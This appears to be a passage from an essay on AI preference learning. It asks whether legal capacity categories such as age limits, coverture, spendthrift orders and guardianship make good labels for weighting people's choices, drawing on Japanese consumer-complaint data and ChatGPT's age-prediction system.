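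According to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, substituted judgment relies on the values that patients held when they were last autonomous. To train a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) on a patient's writing, somebody therefore has to decide when that was and what to do with everything the patient wrote afterwards. Ordinary training skips that decision and teaches the model to predict all of the patient's words, including those written while drunk, manic or confused. If Nina posts forty times a day when she is manic and twice a week when she is well, most of the training data will come from her manic periods.

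The three treatments apply to records as well as purchases. Suppose a man wrote during a severe depression that he would refuse a ventilator. Depression plausibly makes people more likely to refuse, since many depressed patients in the MacArthur study who doubted treatment thought they were too ill for anything to work. If this effect is as strong as Nina's tilt, his message is only 2 to 1 evidence that he would refuse when well. If he had instead written that week that he wanted every possible treatment, the odds would be 28 to 1 that he meant it. A P4 that dropped everything he wrote while depressed would lose this second message, and one that discounted everything he wrote then would underrate it. Ten gloomy messages from the same month should count for little more than one.

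*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others should act on the answer. The first corresponds to a choice's weight as evidence, and the second to its authority. Even a perfect prediction would settle only the factual question. For a young child, that question is itself unclear, because the child has never had capacity. Margo is the contented Alzheimer's patient in Dworkin's example. Developers who trained a P4 only on her writing from before the illness would in effect side with Dworkin against Dresser, and they might not notice that they had taken a side.

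The date after which a system stops using someone's records can matter more than how it interprets them. Bruce DiBella, an animal control officer with undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease, named his nephew as a beneficiary and then made a will, both after the date from which his neurologist thought he was impaired. Suppose we use the same illustrative values of β and assume that, given whether he was impaired, his errors on the two occasions were independent. If the system accepted the neurologist's date and dropped both records, it would learn nothing from them about whether he wanted to leave money to his family. If it kept them and used β = 0.2, they would give odds of 1.5 to 1 that he did. If it treated him as equally likely to have been impaired or well at the time, the odds would be 5 to 1.

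## What goes wrong if legal categories are used as the labels?

Each calculation about Nina's motorcycle required an estimate of how likely she was to be impaired. A developer could use legal categories as labels for impairment, and give less weight to choices by anyone who is under 18, has a guardian or has failed a capacity assessment. In *Law Informs Code* (2022), John Nay, who researches law and AI, argued more generally that AI systems should learn human values from legal materials such as statutes, contracts and court decisions. Neither legislators nor AI developers can foresee every case their instructions will have to cover, but lawyers have had centuries of practice with the problem.

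Later proposals put more stress on obedience. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues for designing AI agents to obey the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, adds that developers could borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation. An AI agent that sold motorcycles would obey the law by refunding the 16-year-old who cancels, and could do so without any view about what he wanted. The problems below arise when a developer uses the same rule to measure how well the 16-year-old chose.

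### A cheap line can be good law

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, classifies laws by when someone decides what they require. Legislators decide what a rule requires in advance, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, a court decides after the fact. A rule usually takes more work to write and less to apply, so it suits situations that come up thousands of times, such as sales to teenagers.

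Suppose 100 17-year-old boys buy motorcycles, and the age limit gives the wrong result for 40 of them because they chose as well as most adults. Individual hearings would cut the mistakes to 10. If each mistake costs $1,000 and each hearing costs $500, the hearings would cost $50,000 in total and prevent only $30,000 in mistakes. The age limit is therefore the better law, even though it misjudges 40 of the boys.

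A preference learner works under different constraints. It may already have a record of how long a boy spent comparing models, and checking that record takes almost no effort, so it has little reason to ignore the record and use his age instead.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer analysed this kind of mismatch in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) with the example of a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy customers. The ban is over-inclusive, since it keeps out a quiet guide dog, and under-inclusive, since it lets in a screaming child. Schauer argued that a rule has to apply even in some cases where it doesn't serve its purpose. If the waiter judged each dog by whether it would annoy anyone, the restaurant would in effect have no rule about dogs.

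A learner should update its estimates when it gets better information, even though a legal rule often should stay fixed. A judge who applies the infancy doctrine has to ignore the boy's two years of saving and research, but a learner can take them into account. Other legal rules have even less to do with measuring capacity. For example, the reason-to-know rule protects honest sellers however impaired the buyer was.

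Legal categories can still supply a starting estimate when a learner knows nothing else about someone. They can also be detailed. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether legislators or courts supply the detail. Legislators could set a complicated rule in advance, with a different result for each combination of age, price and time of day. Shopkeepers would struggle to remember it, but software could apply it easily. Somebody would still need to find evidence about how reliably people choose in each situation, because statutes don't contain it.

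Nay puts more weight on standards than on bright-line rules, partly because judges apply a standard to many different sets of facts and explain their decisions. For capacity, that would mean learning from functional assessments, which are closer to what a learner needs. But Green found that judges tend to infer incapacity from a bad bargain, and a model trained on their assessments could copy this and other habits.

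### Wives and spendthrifts

An age limit tracks real differences in mental capacity on average, but some legal categories have not. For example, under coverture, the common-law doctrine of marriage, husband and wife counted as one person, and the husband acted for both. William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) that marriage suspended "the very being or legal existence of the woman".

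In England in 1850, a woman of 30 with her own shop generally lost the legal power to order stock when she married, even though her judgement was unchanged. She regained that power if her husband died. Rich families could avoid some of this by putting property in trust for a daughter, and a few local customs let wives trade alone.

Suppose a preference learner had taken its weights from that law, using the earlier illustrative values of β, 2 for people with capacity and 0.2 for people without. The wife wants to live near her sister, and the husband wants to live near his office. The learner would treat one choice by him as 7.4 to 1 evidence of what he wanted, and one choice by her as only 1.2 to 1 evidence of what she wanted, so a system that tried to serve them both would mostly act on his preferences.

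Civil-law countries, whose legal systems descend from Roman law, also restrained spendthrifts. Roman magistrates could stop a man from managing an inheritance he was wasting, largely to protect his heirs. Under the French Civil Code of 1804, a court could forbid a spendthrift to borrow, sell property or litigate without a court-appointed adviser, and any relative could ask for the order. Germany kept a similar rule until 1992, and France a version until 2009.

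Marriage was no evidence of how well a woman made choices. For a spendthrift, the evidence that relatives and judges had was his purchases. A man who cared more about racehorses than about leaving money to his nephews could be labelled a spendthrift because of that preference, and the nephews might be the ones who had asked the court to do it. A learner that used the label would then discount the purchases that revealed his preference.

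When John Stuart Mill married Harriet Taylor in 1851, he signed a statement rejecting the powers that coverture would give him over her and her property. But Blackstone had described a wife's disabilities under coverture as "for the most part intended for her protection and benefit", and lawyers explain the infancy doctrine in much the same way. So a rule's protective purpose is poor evidence that the people it covers choose badly.

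Repeal is better evidence, but it can come very late. Parliament removed the last general limits on wives' contracts in 1935, 170 years after Blackstone wrote. A developer in 1850 would have needed other signs. One was that husbands gained control of their wives' property, so they benefited most from a rule that supposedly protected wives. Another was that a wife's contract was generally void, so she couldn't hold the other side to a good bargain, whereas a minor can.

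The law treated wives very differently from widows and single women, so the most useful check would have been to compare women of the same age across these groups. If they chose equally well, the legal category was worthless as a label. Such comparisons need care, because a legal bar can cause the weakness it is supposed to reflect. Wives whom the law had kept out of business for twenty years might have done badly on a test of business judgement.

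By these signs, youth is a safer label than guardianship. Young children do worse than adults in experiments that don't depend on their legal status, and minors can usually keep the contracts they like. A ward often can't, and someone else controls the ward's property. Functional assessments look like better labels than guardianship orders, although the UN's disability committee considers both discriminatory.

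Nay concedes that law partly reflects who held political power in the past, but still regards it as the most legitimate source of society's values for an AI system. That is a reasonable argument about which rules a system should follow, since people can at least vote to change them. But a legitimate rule can still be wrong about what a person wants. The law of 1850 would have been a poor guide to where the wife wanted to live even if every woman in England had voted for it.

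### When the age of majority moves

Repeal can also mislead in the other direction, because governments sometimes change a legal threshold for reasons unrelated to how well people choose. The common-law age of majority was 21 for centuries, and the traditional explanation is that a knight's heir could fight in heavy armour by then. Parliament cut it to 18 for England and Wales from 1 January 1970. Most American states did the same within a few years, while 18-year-olds were getting the vote and the army was drafting young men for Vietnam.

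A 19-year-old who bought a motorcycle in London on New Year's Eve 1969 could escape the contract, but one who bought it two days later could not. A system that weighted choices by legal capacity would have treated the first purchase as nearly worthless evidence of the buyer's preferences and the second as strong evidence.

Japan made a similar change recently enough for good data to be available. According to *Official Age of Adulthood in Japan Lowered to 18*, a revision of the Civil Code lowered the age of adulthood to 18 on 1 April 2022. It had been 20 since a proclamation of 1876. About two million people aged 18 and 19 could now take out a loan or sign a phone contract without a parent's consent, but they lost the right to cancel a contract because of their age. The Japan Times (2022) reported fears that this would expose them to scams.

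The fears had some basis. Under the old law, Kanagawa Prefecture, south of Tokyo, received 1.7 to 1.8 times as many consumer complaints from 20-year-olds as from 19-year-olds. The prefecture expected dishonest businesses to target the new adults. If losing the right to cancel contracts caused the jump at age 20, lowering the age of adulthood to 18 should have moved the jump to 18.

*The State of Consumer Trouble among 18- and 19-Year-Olds* (2023), by Japan's National Consumer Affairs Center, compared the first fiscal year under the new law with the year before. The law took effect on 1 April, the first day of Japan's fiscal year.

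| | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints, ages 18–19 | 8,536 | 9,907 | +16% |
| Hair-removal salons, ages 18–19 | 203 | 1,222 | 6 times as many |
| Everything else, ages 18–19 | 8,333 | 8,685 | +4% |
| Everything else, ages 20–29 | 77,508 | 73,553 | −5% |
| Average value of the contract, ages 18–19 | 174,451 yen | 235,958 yen | +35% |

Hair-removal salons account for about three-quarters of the rise. Some of those complaints followed the bankruptcy of one business. People in their twenties, who were already adults before the law changed, also made more than four times as many complaints about such salons as the year before. Excluding salons, complaints rose slightly among 18- and 19-year-olds and fell slightly among people in their twenties, so the law may have had a modest effect. But 18- and 19-year-olds had made more complaints in total in both fiscal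 2019 and fiscal 2020, when the old law still protected them, so a change of this size could easily be chance.

Later figures don't show a surge either. *Consumer affairs consultation topics in 2022*, a summary of a government white paper, found no significant change in complaint numbers. Gifu Prefecture reports 9,242 complaints for what appears to be fiscal 2024, over 700 fewer than the year before. About four years after the change, the consumer centre in Nara Prefecture still saw no great difference. Nara's *Consumer Education for Young People* (2026) describes the centre's work in schools.

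The jump in complaints has also mostly stayed at 20. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Overview of Young People's Consumer Complaints*, which runs to September 2025, still shows a sharp rise from that age. Gifu also reports more complaints from 20-year-olds than from young people of any other age. But it gets more from 18-year-olds than from those aged 16 or 17, which it blames on businesses that target new adults. Jobs, credit cards and living alone may explain more of the old jump than the law does.

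The average value of the contracts rose by a third, and in Tokyo it has stayed high since. The Tokyo government says this is because 18- and 19-year-olds can now easily buy on credit or pay later. They were probably no worse at choosing in April than in March, but their mistakes could cost them more.

Complaints are a rough measure of bad choices, because some concern parcels that nobody ordered and others come from people who chose sensibly before the salon went bankrupt. The change in the law could also have made complaining less worthwhile, because 19-year-olds lost an automatic right to cancel that an adviser could have helped them use. So we can't conclude from the figures that young people chose equally well in both years, but they give no reason for a learner to have treated young people's choices differently as soon as the law changed.

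Legal capacity can still affect how strongly a choice indicates a preference, because it can change what is at stake. A 19-year-old who knows he can cancel may sign a contract for a motorcycle before he has made up his mind. If the contract would bind him, he has more reason to think first, so his signature is somewhat better evidence that he wants the motorcycle at that price. A learner should therefore record whether a choice was reversible. It could adjust for this in the same way when a 50-year-old woman orders four coats from a shop with free returns.

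### Adults who don't read their contracts

A legal age limit, wherever it is set, leaves out most of the people who make bad choices. People under 30 made only 12.6% of Tokyo's complaints in fiscal 2024. In the national figures for fiscal 2022, people in their twenties made about 8,500 complaints for each year of age, compared with about 5,000 for 18- and 19-year-olds.

Lewis (2020) argues in *Pervasive Infancy* that American adults are no better placed than children to enter most of the consumer contracts they sign, and should be able to use the same protections. He begins with two men who own a sandwich shop and had taught themselves a good deal of arbitration law to argue about the suspension of the football player Tom Brady. When he asked how often they read the small print in their own contracts, they said not often.

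The shop owners were clearly able to understand arbitration, so Lewis needs an account of capacity that doesn't depend only on mental ability. He uses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that people's capability depends on their circumstances as well as their abilities. Someone who is fasting could choose to eat, while someone who is starving has no food, although their bodies may be in the same state. In Lewis's view, a clever adult who faces forty pages of terms and can't change any of them is like the starving person.

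Lewis cites a study that tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read very little of it. He thinks addiction and the methods businesses use to capture attention make the problem worse.

Melvin Eisenberg, a contracts scholar whom Lewis discusses, explains the same behaviour as a sensible choice. Terms take time to read and are hard to understand, and the seller won't change them, so consumers decide to stay ignorant. Lewis replies that people lack the time and mental capacity to do anything else. Each is probably right about some people. On either account, clicking "I agree" gives a preference learner almost no evidence that someone wanted an arbitration clause.

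The same click can be good evidence about the product. A woman who pays 60 dollars for photo-editing software without opening the licence probably knows what the software does and what it costs. Lewis has strong evidence about small print, but much weaker evidence about whether adults know which products they want. A learner that relied on his article to give adults' purchases as little weight as a small child's would discard most of what it could learn about adults.

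Charles Fried made the main objection from autonomy in *Contract as Promise*. He argued that if we refuse to hold a man to an obligation he chose, we don't take him seriously as a person. "We infantilize him", he wrote, as we properly do with the very young. Lewis answers that this assumes vulnerable people have a lower standing, and he gives Stephen Hawking and Helen Keller among his counterexamples. He adds that his nine-year-old son is better than he is at learning languages, and that they are equally bad at mending a lawnmower.

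Fried's objection is about authority, and it has much less force against a system that only learns preferences. We can hold a man to a contract out of respect for him and still doubt that he wanted every term in it. The objection would apply again if the system used its doubts to justify blocking his purchases.

Another objection is commercial. If every adult could cancel a contract as a minor can under the majority American rule, any buyer could wreck a motorcycle and ask for the full price back. Dealers would raise their prices or stop selling on credit, and careful buyers would cover the losses caused by careless ones. Lewis's proposal is narrower, covering only consumer contracts where the evidence shows that adults and children are in the same position, but sellers would still have to guess which contracts a court would include.

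Japanese law has a way to protect adults without treating them as minors. The National Consumer Affairs Center describes a student who went to a hair-removal salon for an advertised cheap trial session on his beard. Staff told him an unlimited plan was available only that day. He said he wanted to think about it at home and wasn't sure he could pay, but they kept pressing him and he was too frightened to leave. An employee guessed his income and wrote it on the credit form.

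Customers of any age can cancel many long beauty contracts, door-to-door sales and telephone sales within eight days. They can also cancel if a business wouldn't let them leave when they asked to. Since June 2023, they may be able to cancel if a seller stopped them from consulting someone, such as a parent.

These rules label the situation in which someone chose, which makes them more useful to a preference learner than the age of majority. The student's signature is weak evidence that he wanted the plan, and it would be almost as weak if he were 45. A learner could look for a deadline, a refusal to let the customer leave, or a form filled in by somebody else. Legislators chose these signs for their own purposes too, including deterring dishonest sellers, so a developer would still have to test how much each one distorts people's choices.

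### Age prediction in chatbots

AI companies already use age as a status test, and they often have to guess it. In November 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chats to people under 18, relying partly on software that estimates age. OpenAI announced its own age-estimation system for ChatGPT in September 2025 and began introducing it widely in January 2026, as its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes.

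OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals used to predict a user's age: the general topics they talk about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave and can change later. If the system predicts that someone may be under 18, it reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and extreme dieting advice, and stops showing advertisements.

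An adult wrongly placed in the under-18 group can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that checks ages, and OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. A thoughtful 17-year-old has no equivalent remedy, because she can prove her age but not her maturity. An adult who is drunk or manic stays in the adult group.

The help page says that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. At that rate, the system would classify about 12 million minors as adults. This mattered because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would produce erotic text. In *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, Keegan describes staff who worried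 that minors would get access and that users would become emotionally dependent. OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely.

There is less information about adults being misclassified as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version who resented having to give more personal details to get out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ChatGPT also has 800 million adult users and misclassifies 5% of them. The teenage version would then contain 88 million minors and 40 million adults, so nearly a third of its users would be adults. Fewer than 2% of the adult version's users would be minors.

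For protecting children, that could be an acceptable result. A 15-year-old who gets sexual roleplay may come to real harm, while an adult who loses it can send a selfie to prove her age, though she gives up some privacy. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would use the teenage version when in doubt. A preference learner shouldn't copy that policy, just as it shouldn't treat doubt about whether Margaret is content in the care home as proof that she is unhappy.

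The flag would be an even worse measure of reliability because OpenAI's system infers it from behaviour. The system might well take a man of 35 for a teenager if he likes cartoons, is taking a school maths course and mostly uses ChatGPT at four in the afternoon. If OpenAI therefore gave his ratings of ChatGPT's answers less weight, his liking for cartoons would be part of the reason his preferences counted for less. French courts did much the same to the man who loved racehorses, although he did get a hearing.
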